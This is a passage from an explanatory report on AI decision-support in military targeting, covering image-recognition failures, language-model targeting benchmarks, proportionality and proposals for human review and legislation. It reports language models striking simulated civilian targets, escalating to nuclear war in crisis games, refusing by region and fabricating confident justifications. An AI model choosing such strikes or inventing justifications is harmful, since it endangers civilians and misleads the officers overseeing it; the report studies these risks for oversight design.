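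By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who notices only signs of innocence will let real fighters go. In both cases, a check is useful only if either result can change the estimate. If a suspicious answer would raise the probability that someone is a fighter, an innocent answer has to lower it. The drone crew in Uruzgan broke this rule when they treated even the convoy's turn away from the troops as a sign of attack.

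## How much context a machine can take into account

Software can apply the same calculation to every sign it receives, including signs of innocence that a frightened reviewer would explain away, but only if someone has put the information into a form it can process. A commander deciding about the truck with the tubes might want to know what stands beside it today, who used the building last year, whether farmers are moving pipes this month, and how much civilian harm is justified to destroy a launcher. Software can help a lot with some of these questions and hardly at all with others.

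| Context | Example | What software can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded and current | This morning's image of the truck | Search it, measure it and combine it with other data | The software may misread the image |
| Recorded, but old or in another system | An analyst's note that a barracks has become a school | Compare dates and flag contradictions | Someone has to connect the systems and request the comparison |
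| Known locally but not recorded | Farmers take turns watering their fields at night | Nothing until somebody records it | The people who know may not realise that it matters |
| A value judgement | How many civilian deaths a launcher can justify | Apply a limit that a person has set | No data can establish the right limit |

Software can take some local knowledge into account once a person enters it. If an officer rings a district official, learns that the canal has opened and records this in the system, the software can give less weight to night-time digging for every flag in the valley, though the entry may be out of date by autumn. A value judgement remains a judgement after someone enters it in a database. An entry that reads "maximum four civilian deaths" records an order, which software can enforce without any evidence that four is the right number.

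### Why image recognition fails in new places

Even a current image helps only if the software can interpret it. Often it cannot, because the conditions in which a force uses the system differ from those in which developers trained or tested it, a difference known as context shift. A computer-vision model learns which patterns of pixels accompany each label in its training images. If most of the tanks in those images stood on sand, the model may depend on the contrast between dark metal and pale ground, or on the sharp shadow under the hull. Snow changes the contrast, cloud removes the shadow and trees hide part of the outline.

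Soldiers create the same effect deliberately with camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers automatic targeting more useful in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open.

Many classifiers can give an unfamiliar vehicle a high score for the wrong label because they divide 100 per cent among the labels they were trained on. If a model's only labels are "tank", "car" and "rocket launcher", it may give a truck full of pipes 85 per cent for "rocket launcher" because the truck looks even less like a tank or a car. The score only compares the available labels, so a high score does not show that the right one is among them.

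A model can therefore report high confidence when it is wrong. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, called the system "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Maven has had similar trouble. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that Maven's models had become good enough in deserts before the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine the models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. The Maven team gathered new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the models, and accuracy began to recover. Manson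 points out that this took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war.

| System and conditions | Reported accuracy | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Philippines | 30% or lower | Before its use in Ukraine | The Wire China |
| Experimental Air Force system, real conditions | About 25% | 2021 | Military Times |
| Maven in Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | From 2022 | The Wire China |
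| Maven overall | About 60% | Published in 2024 | Military Times |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Published in 2024 | Military Times |
| Human analysts | 84% | Published in 2024 | Military Times |

The last three figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and they may not describe Maven in 2026. More recently, Manson reports that the military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But she also reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can interrupt the tracking.

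### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Two systems can both be described as 60 per cent accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose there are 100 rocket launchers in a province. One system finds 60 of them, misses 40 and raises no false alarms. Another finds all 100 but also sends a reviewer 67 ordinary trucks labelled as launchers, so about 60 per cent of its labels are correct.

The comparison with human analysts also leaves out how much ground each can cover. Manson says the Maven team found it hard to judge its models partly because nobody had measured how well people did the same job. The team also thought the comparison unfair, since software can search areas far too large for people. If 1,000 military vehicles are spread evenly across a province, analysts who have time to examine a tenth of it and are 84 per cent accurate will find 84. Software that searches the whole province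 and detects 60 per cent will find 600. But if four in ten of its labels are wrong, analysts will have 1,000 detections to check, 400 of them false.

The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Algorithms can search on a larger scale than people, but not necessarily more accurately, and they help where the objects have definable signatures. A tank has such a signature, but a fighter in ordinary clothes may not.

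An unreliable detector can still help direct attention. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. During one live raid, however, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The troops had good reason to want to know about them, but the detection did not show whether the person was a gunman or a frightened villager.

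### Language models and the name of a region

Language models can take in kinds of context that image models cannot, because a planner can describe a ceasefire or a local custom to them in a sentence. They may not use this information well, however. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose targets.

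Each model ran 30 simulated air conflicts, in which it controlled six unnamed countries for 14 turns. On each turn, it chose up to three actions for each country from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

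Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. A strike on a purely civilian target appears to break the rule of distinction, while a strike on a dual-use target may be lawful but needs careful assessment. To measure tolerance for harm, he used three past attacks to assign each type of civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. He then recorded the average value of each model's strikes and the highest value in each simulation.

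| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

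Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. But a deliberate attack on a refugee camp is unlawful however rare it is, and all three models chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

Drinkall set ten of each model's simulations in each of three regions, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and kept everything else in the scenario the same. The region had no significant effect on strikes against civilian targets, but it did affect dual-use strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more of them in the Middle East and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe. GPT-4o showed a similar difference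 of 41 per cent, but it was not significant after Drinkall corrected for the number of comparisons.

The models may have learned assumptions about certain regions from writing about past wars. They may also have made a reasonable inference, since bridges and railways probably matter less in a conflict at sea. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. In either case, a planner who changed only the region's name could get a different list of targets without supplying any information about the people who live there.

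Drinkall acknowledges that a list that was half strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that ten simulations per region are too few to detect small differences. The simulations also left out uncertain information, which is a large part of real targeting. No humans played the same scenarios for comparison, so the results do not show that officers would have chosen better.

### Tests of newer language models

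All three of those models are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 136 scenarios were based on wars since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed, and each model was asked to recommend a course of action. Military lawyers wrote the checklists for marking the answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the situations that tested a legal limit, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 39 per cent. Troops may need small models if they lose their connection to a data centre. Compliance by one of these models fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent when it was compressed to save memory.

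When models broke the law, it was usually because they had failed to identify a legal limit that applied, and those that identified more limits complied more often. Context also affected their tactical choices. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open country and 0.80 in cities, where there are more civilians and protected buildings to consider. The researchers report that deleting between 20 and 80 per cent of the sentences in each scenario severely reduced performance.

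Refusals also varied by region. All three commercial models refused to answer scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any that were set in the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues describe the violence as comparable. The scenarios named no countries, so the models presumably recognised the conflict from other details.

These exact scores call for caution. Three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also marked the answers. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so it is unclear which version the researchers used. The gap between large and small models is probably too wide for either problem to explain, but the ranking of the top three may not be reliable.

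A model can also know a rule without applying it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the force must take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

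GPT-4o scored 95.4 per cent on these questions, the joint highest result, but it attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a high score on questions about the rules is weak evidence of how a model will choose targets over many turns.

Newer models also differ in how far they escalate. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude escalated to a consistently high level, while Gemini varied more and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. The simulations involved strategic decisions rather than choices of individual targets, but the results suggest that replacing one model with another in a planning system could change the system's advice even if the inputs stayed the same.

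### The case for more automated checking

Many mistakes in earlier cases involved information that somebody already had. Software can compare a ten-year-old satellite image with a recent one, look for a new wall or a football pitch, and search maps and websites for a school at the same coordinates. It could check every building on a list of 1,000 targets this way, the last as thoroughly as the first.

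Palantir has reportedly added a function like this to Maven since the strike on the school at Minab. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function rechecks the underlying intelligence, looks for facts that would disqualify a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has caught some anomalies, according to the report, which the Los Angeles Times carried. The claim comes from one unnamed person, who did not say how many mistakes the function had missed or how often it had flagged a valid target.

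A function like this could save a lot of work even if it made mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are no longer military, and that the software flags 40 of these but also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Staff then have 135 targets to examine closely instead of 1,000. The remaining 865 still include ten that are no longer military, and staff will attack all ten if they treat the lack of a flag as proof that a target is sound.

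Software could also detect civilians whom people overlook. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who blamed the deaths in the 2021 Kabul strike on delays in putting AI on drone cameras. Software might well have detected the child in the video. It would have been less likely to correct the main error, because a container of water can look the same from above as a container of explosives. The people watching the video needed to know an aid worker's daily routine to tell them apart.

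Automation could free people to find out such things. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post in which Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says that AI tools can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. If a staff of ten saves 40 hours on a target list, the software does not determine whether they use that time to telephone people who know the area or to produce a longer list.

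### Information that the system never received

Some software explains a recommendation by highlighting the inputs that most affected the score, such as the shape of the tubes or the truck's route. The explanation cannot include information the software was never given, such as a local irrigation custom, and the screen will not show that it is missing. A reviewer may see five sensible reasons and conclude that the software accounted for everything important.

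The same problem affects searches that find nothing. "No school found" may mean that the software checked current maps and the building is not a school, or that it searched only one old database. A function that reviews only the intelligence already in Maven would miss a note in an unconnected system, such as the note about the Minab school, but it might still catch the mistake by comparing satellite images.

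A language model can make the gap harder to see. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications. If a reviewer asks whether local customs could explain the tubes, a model may write fluently about farming in the region even if it has no information about this district. Its answer could be true of the country as a whole but wrong about the valley.

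### When a number hides a judgement

Recorded data can also make a decision seem more settled than it is. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that decision-support systems encourage commanders to treat proportionality as a calculation. The legal test is what a reasonable, competent commander would decide in the circumstances, which depends on moral and legal judgement as well as estimates of harm. Dorsey accepts that these systems can improve situational awareness and help prevent violations of the law, but thinks their speed and scale worsen a problem that predates them.

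That older problem is the use of casualty cut-off values. A cut-off determines only who has to approve a strike, but staff may come to treat any strike below it as proportionate. Software that forecasts deaths and compares them with the cut-off makes this easier, because the result looks like that of a legal test. In Dorsey's view, the commander's role may then shrink to confirming a calculation.

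Even an accurate forecast can hide an important choice. Suppose software predicts an average of four civilian deaths from each of two strikes. The first will almost certainly kill four people. The second has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of hitting a crowded shelter and killing 40. If the cut-off is an average of five deaths, the system treats the two strikes alike. A commander who saw the full forecast might accept one and refuse the other, and two reasonable commanders might disagree about which to accept.

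Before the software produces a number, someone also has to decide whether to count injuries, and whether to count patients who die a week later because the strike cut off a hospital's electricity. Drinkall's benchmark assigns 210 expected deaths to a strike on a hospital, regardless of the hospital's size, the time of day or whether the attacker gave a warning. Drinkall says these values are suitable only for comparing models.

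Dorsey also expects the first number on the screen to influence the commander's own estimate, an effect known as anchoring. The experiment by Statman and his co-authors only partly supports this, because a suggested number influenced academics and the public but had no detectable effect on officers. However, that number was hypothetical, not a forecast from a system officers use every day. Dorsey is also concerned that commanders who rely on software will gradually lose the ability to judge proportionality themselves. This is plausible, but her argument rests mainly on legal reasoning and research from other fields.

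The strongest reply to Dorsey is that unaided human judgement is also unreliable, as the officers' widely differing limits in the same experiment suggest. Forecasts at least give officers the same starting point, and a range of outcomes would show more of what the choice involves than a single average does. This weakens the case against using numbers at all, but it does not answer Dorsey's main objection, because neither a forecast nor a range shows how many deaths are excessive.

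### What better data would change

Better data would answer most objections about stale records and unfamiliar terrain. If a force connects its databases, dates every entry and rephotographs its fixed targets, software can find many of the contradictions that people missed at Minab. Collecting images of tanks in snow will help models recognise more of them. Both improvements take money and time. According to Manson, the US agency that oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract just for labelling data. An enemy can also respond to each improvement with new camouflage.

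Data can only partly resolve objections about local customs. Researchers could count how many civilians in a district carry rifles and correct the likelihood ratio accordingly. But nobody will collect figures on a custom they haven't thought to ask about, and the figures can go out of date within a season.

In war there may also be too few confirmed cases to measure a system's local performance. Suppose software flags 20 men in a new valley, and investigators later establish that 17 were fighters. That is 85 per cent accuracy, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 62 to 97 per cent. A commander who needs to be 80 per cent sure cannot tell from these cases whether the software is good enough there.

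Predictions about what people will do are harder to improve than measurements of what is there. CSET distinguishes predictions that follow physical laws from those that depend on human interaction, which lack accurate models and direct observations. Software can predict where a rocket will land far more reliably than whether the crew will fire it. More video might reveal the crew's habits, but the crew may not have decided whether to fire, or may change its mind when it hears a drone.

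Data cannot settle a disagreement about values. Suppose two commanders know for certain that a truck is a loaded launcher, that destroying it will kill six civilians and that its rockets would otherwise kill between five and ten soldiers. One may consider the six deaths excessive and the other may not. Data also cannot determine whether they should spare an enemy whom the law allows them to kill. Software can show both commanders the same facts and apply a limit on civilian deaths, but one of them has to set that limit.

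## Designing human oversight that depends on context

Governments widely accept that people must remain responsible for attacks, but their standards don't specify how much a person has to know before approving one. An officer who spends ten minutes reviewing a recommendation to strike a truck carrying tubes and an officer who approves it after ten seconds have both made a human decision, so useful oversight has to distinguish between them. Oversight also has to vary with the situation, because ten minutes may be too long when rockets are about to hit a port and too short for a building that nobody has checked in ten years.

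### Official standards

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required since 2012 that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American officials have defended the phrase as deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

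Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar standard in its 2022 policy on military AI, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can meet this standard by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. Under the second option, an officer might restrict a weapon to one valley for one hour and then make no further decisions.

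A 2025 draft from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines two things that a person can have separately. An officer who understands a target thoroughly but can't recall the missile has judgement without control. Another officer may be able to abort the strike but have very little basis for judgement, knowing only that a yellow box is on the screen.

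These standards are about weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the talks concern weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike. If Maven recommends the truck as a target and an officer orders the strike, the attack falls outside that description, even if the officer had only seconds to decide.

Small differences in wording can move this boundary. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The word "or" makes the definition broader than one that requires a weapon to both select and engage. But the definition still covers only weapons, and a platform for analysing intelligence may not be one.

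The clearest exception is a proposal in the House of Representatives' draft of the 2027 defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes it as covering systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. The proposal names target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations.

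| Text | Standard | What it covers | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Only as part of a weapon |
| UK policy, 2022 | Context-appropriate human involvement | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Only through general principles for military AI |
| UN draft, 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Weapons that select and engage targets without intervention | No |
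| House draft, 2026 | Guidelines that the Pentagon would write or revise | Systems that influence decisions about force | Yes |

The law of war and the Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI apply to decision-support systems, but no widely adopted standard yet specifies what a person must check before accepting a software recommendation.

### The November 2026 review conference

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

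A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

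Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Some governments rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*.

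The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Even if the experts produce a binding treaty in 2028, it will probably not apply to a platform like Maven unless states also widen its scope. Armed forces that want better review of recommendations will have to design it themselves.

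### What the reviewer should see

Before the strikes in Uruzgan, Kabul and Minab, someone had an important fact or could have found it. A better procedure would give such facts to the person deciding and delay the strike if one was missing.

The display should first show where and when developers tested the system. Suppose they tested the launcher detector in a desert in summer, and the truck is now in snow. The screen should show "not tested in snow" instead of 85 per cent, because reviewers may find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. CSET similarly advises commanders to define clearly what each decision-support system is for and to train its users to recognise its limits.

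Each fact in the file also needs a date and an origin. The table shows what a reviewer might see for the truck, though the time limits are invented.

| Fact | Origin | Age | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes on a flatbed truck | Drone video | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Current |
| Nobody within 50 metres | Same drone video | 25 minutes | 10 minutes | Expired |
| Building beside the truck is a military store | Target database | 6 years | 6 months | Expired |
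| Farmers are moving irrigation pipes | Phone call to a district official | 3 weeks | End of the planting season | Current |

The reviewer can see that someone needs to look again for bystanders and find out who uses the building. Listing each fact's origin also helps prevent double counting, since a reviewer can tell when two facts come from the same video. Each fact's age has to be counted from the original observation. If a clerk copies a 2013 classification into a new database in 2026, the information is still 13 years old.

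A force can set each time limit by how quickly that kind of fact changes. If *r* is the share of sites that change use each year, and *a* is the largest acceptable chance that an entry is wrong because its site has changed use, the limit is roughly *a*/*r* years. If 1 per cent of sites change use each year and the acceptable chance is 0.5 per cent, the limit is six months. In a city where displaced families are moving into empty buildings, 1 per cent of sites might change use every week, and the limit would be three and a half days.

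When information about a target passes its time limit, the target should come off the list until someone checks the information again. A warning that anyone can dismiss offers much less protection. Commanders reportedly approved strikes in Iran despite alerts about old entries. In an emergency, commanders could still override the time limit if they give their name and a reason.

### Who approves, and when an approval lapses

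Someone outside the strike team should review civilian life around the target. The strike team may have spent hours building a case for the attack, and its commander may judge it by how many targets it produces. The reviewer should begin with the map and ask who lives, works, studies and prays there, before seeing the software's label. The reviewer also needs the power to pause a strike, because in Uruzgan, sound advice never reached the officer who authorised the attack.

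Large cuts to the Pentagon's civilian harm staff have left fewer people to do this. Congress requires the Pentagon to maintain a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* said the Trump administration has sought to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law first. Even if the centre stays open, doctrine writers in the United States can't replace a reviewer at the headquarters that chooses the targets.

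The level of approval should depend on the quality of the information as well as the expected number of deaths. A forecast of no civilian deaths is unreliable if it relies on old information that a building is a barracks. A more senior officer should therefore decide on a strike if key information has expired and staff can't replace it, or if the software is working outside its tested conditions. Staff should send any doubts and dissent with the file, because a senior officer who receives only a one-line summary may know less about the problem than the officer who referred the case.

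An approval should also list the facts it depends on, so that staff know when to reopen it. Suppose a headquarters approves a strike on an arms depot beside an abandoned village. If a local truce lets families return, the forecast of civilian harm is out of date. If the government replaces "reasonable certainty" with "near certainty", staff have to review every strike that was approved under the old standard and has not yet been carried out. In the farming valley, once the canal opens in April, staff should reopen any approval that relies on someone digging at night.

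Software can compare hundreds of pending approvals with each new report and return the affected ones to a reviewer. But it can't react to a change that nobody has reported, so each approval also needs an expiry date.

Staff should record refusals and the reasons for them. Otherwise one officer may refuse a target and another may approve it later that day without knowing what the first one found. Refusals can also reveal a fault in the software. If reviewers reject 30 flags in one valley because the detector flagged irrigation pipes, developers have a reason to stop using it there until they correct the fault.

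Records also help people outside the strike team find out what happened. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that after the Minab strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether people reviewed AI output and at what point. A dated record of each decision would answer both questions. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, recommends that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use.

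If reviewers must record their reasons and commanders treat a refusal as a sign of low productivity, reviewers will learn to approve doubtful cases or to choose whichever reason attracts the fewest questions. An inspector outside the chain of command could reduce this pressure by reading a sample of approvals as closely as a sample of refusals.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A force can follow every step of such a procedure and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. It could find out by planting mistakes in some of the files they review. Airport security services test screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A headquarters could give its reviewers a file that labels a site as a barracks when the latest image shows a playground. Testers should use invented sites, and the system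 should remove each test case before anyone can send it to a weapon, so that a missed error can't kill anyone.

The test should also include sound recommendations, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every error. Suppose one reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors and refuses 10 of 100 sound recommendations, while another catches 95 errors but refuses 60 sound recommendations. The second reviewer catches more errors but would block most legitimate strikes.

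Small tests give only a rough estimate of how well a reviewer detects errors. A reviewer who catches eight errors out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. A single officer may never see 100 planted errors, but a headquarters can combine results from its whole staff.

The detection rate for planted errors shows roughly what share of real mistakes will get through, if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Testers can easily plant an expired database entry, but not a misunderstanding of a local custom they have never heard of.

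The military should publish the rates, separately for each broad type of error. Without them, the public has to trust that a person in the loop makes a difference. Recent figures for a particular headquarters might help an enemy design deceptions. A government could therefore delay publication or combine figures from several commands, but that risk doesn't justify keeping every figure secret indefinitely.

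### How much time each review gets

All of this takes time, and reviewers may have very little. Probasco's figures, a team of 20 and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, would allow 72 seconds for each decision if all 20 people worked only on these decisions, but some would have had other work. Neither figure measures how fast people review targets in combat.

If *n* reviewers work full time, *r* recommendations arrive each hour and *k* people must examine each one, reviewers have 3,600*n*/(*rk*) seconds for each examination.

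| Recommendations an hour | One reviewer for each | Three reviewers for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 250 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| 100 | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 40 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

Requiring three reviewers to agree may not be worth the lost time. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of 100 wrong recommendations. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same one less than 1 per cent of the time. But if 15 of the errors cannot be detected from the file, all three will miss those 15 however carefully they read. Using three reviewers then reduces the number of missed errors only from 20 to about 15, and giving each reviewer less time may cancel even that gain. If each also independently refuses 10 per cent of sound targets, together they will block 27 per cent. A single reviewer with time to consult an outside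 source might do better.

A headquarters can also give some recommendations more review time than others. Twenty reviewers have 20 working hours between them per hour. If they dismiss 900 recommendations in ten seconds each, they use two and a half of those hours and have ten and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100. For this to be safe, reviewers should only be able to dismiss or postpone a target in ten seconds, never approve it. The force will miss some real targets through these quick dismissals, and it can estimate how many by fully reviewing a sample of the dismissed recommendations.

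Cases can wait a long time for review even when the reviewer has enough time, on average, to handle them all. Suppose a civilian harm specialist needs an average of ten minutes per case. Under a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait is about ten minutes if three cases arrive each hour. If five arrive each hour, the specialist still has some free time on average, but the average wait rises to 50 minutes. A commander under pressure may then start skipping the specialist. The force needs more reviewers than the average workload suggests, or it has to attack no faster than cases can be reviewed.

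Human review is much easier to schedule for fixed targets. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 500 hours, or 63 people working one eight-hour day. Staff could have done much of the review of buildings weeks before the war.

### What buyers of military software have to ask for

Reviewers will see test conditions and expiry dates only if the software is built to show them, which depends partly on what the government asks for when it buys a system. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Pentagon's main process for acquiring software. They invented a programme that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, then traced it through the planning documents an acquisition team would have to write. For comparison,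 they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

Of the five concerns on which the official guidance was rated, only testing received the top rating, "explicit", because supplementary guidance asks teams to describe how an AI system performs across different operating conditions. A reviewer needs similar information on the screen. But the core instructions leave much of it out, so a team that overlooks the supplementary guidance may test its targeting software as if it were ordinary software.

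Human oversight was rated "partial". The guidance covers accountability and intended uses, but it does not require a section on them in a planning document, a review gate or a standard test for a decision. The rules for retraining a model also set no firm trigger for action when performance declines. The guidance on tracing a system's history was also rated partial, as it doesn't clearly require teams to keep records linking each release to its training data, model version and settings. Lugo and Davis warn that after a targeting failure, a team might be unable to tell whether an attacker had tampered with the data or the software.

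The flight planner had fewer of these problems because it used established data and behaved predictably, which suggests that much of the difficulty is specific to AI. However, one person made all the ratings, the targeting programme was imaginary, and the study covered only the planning phase. Its evidence is about gaps in written guidance, which a capable team may fill without being told to.

A contract could fill some of these gaps by requiring the supplier to display the age of each fact, block expired entries and record refusals. It should also name who is responsible for finding contradictions in the data, a point in dispute after the Minab strike.

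### Proposals in Congress

Congress has begun to consider decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), the notice for a hearing on 16 September, covers both. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other organisations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission can hold hearings and publicise a problem, but it can't write legislation.

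A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put AI adoption ahead of effective governance, and were concerned that this might have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved the most detailed proposal in June, as part of its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft is also more specific than the directive about what this phrase means. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect reports of failures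 and near misses.

The draft would also require tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon's operational testing office would oversee these tests, although the latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft both urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and tightens the rules on them.

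Several steps of the procedure seem to be missing from that description. Records of target-selection logic document what the software did, but an investigator would also need to know what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and why someone approved or refused. The description also does not mention time limits on information, civilian reviewers outside the strike team or tests of how often people catch errors. The repository could help with those tests if the Pentagon's definition of a near miss includes errors that reviewers caught.

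The House draft would instead leave the Pentagon to write the guidelines for systems that recommend targets, under Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee print. The House bill would also set up a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities and, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, a framework for deploying AI models faster. Combining the House's wider coverage with the Senate's more specific duties could produce a stronger bill than either.

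Congress had not agreed on a final text by late November 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version. Lawmakers hoped to pass a joint bill by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Negotiators could still change or remove any of these provisions.

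They might also return later. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate text is largely based on, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee.

### The cost of delay

People can die during a longer review if the target is about to attack. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that targeting procedures built for counter-insurgency would work in a much faster and larger war with a country such as China. A force facing hundreds of mobile missile launchers couldn't call a district official about each one.

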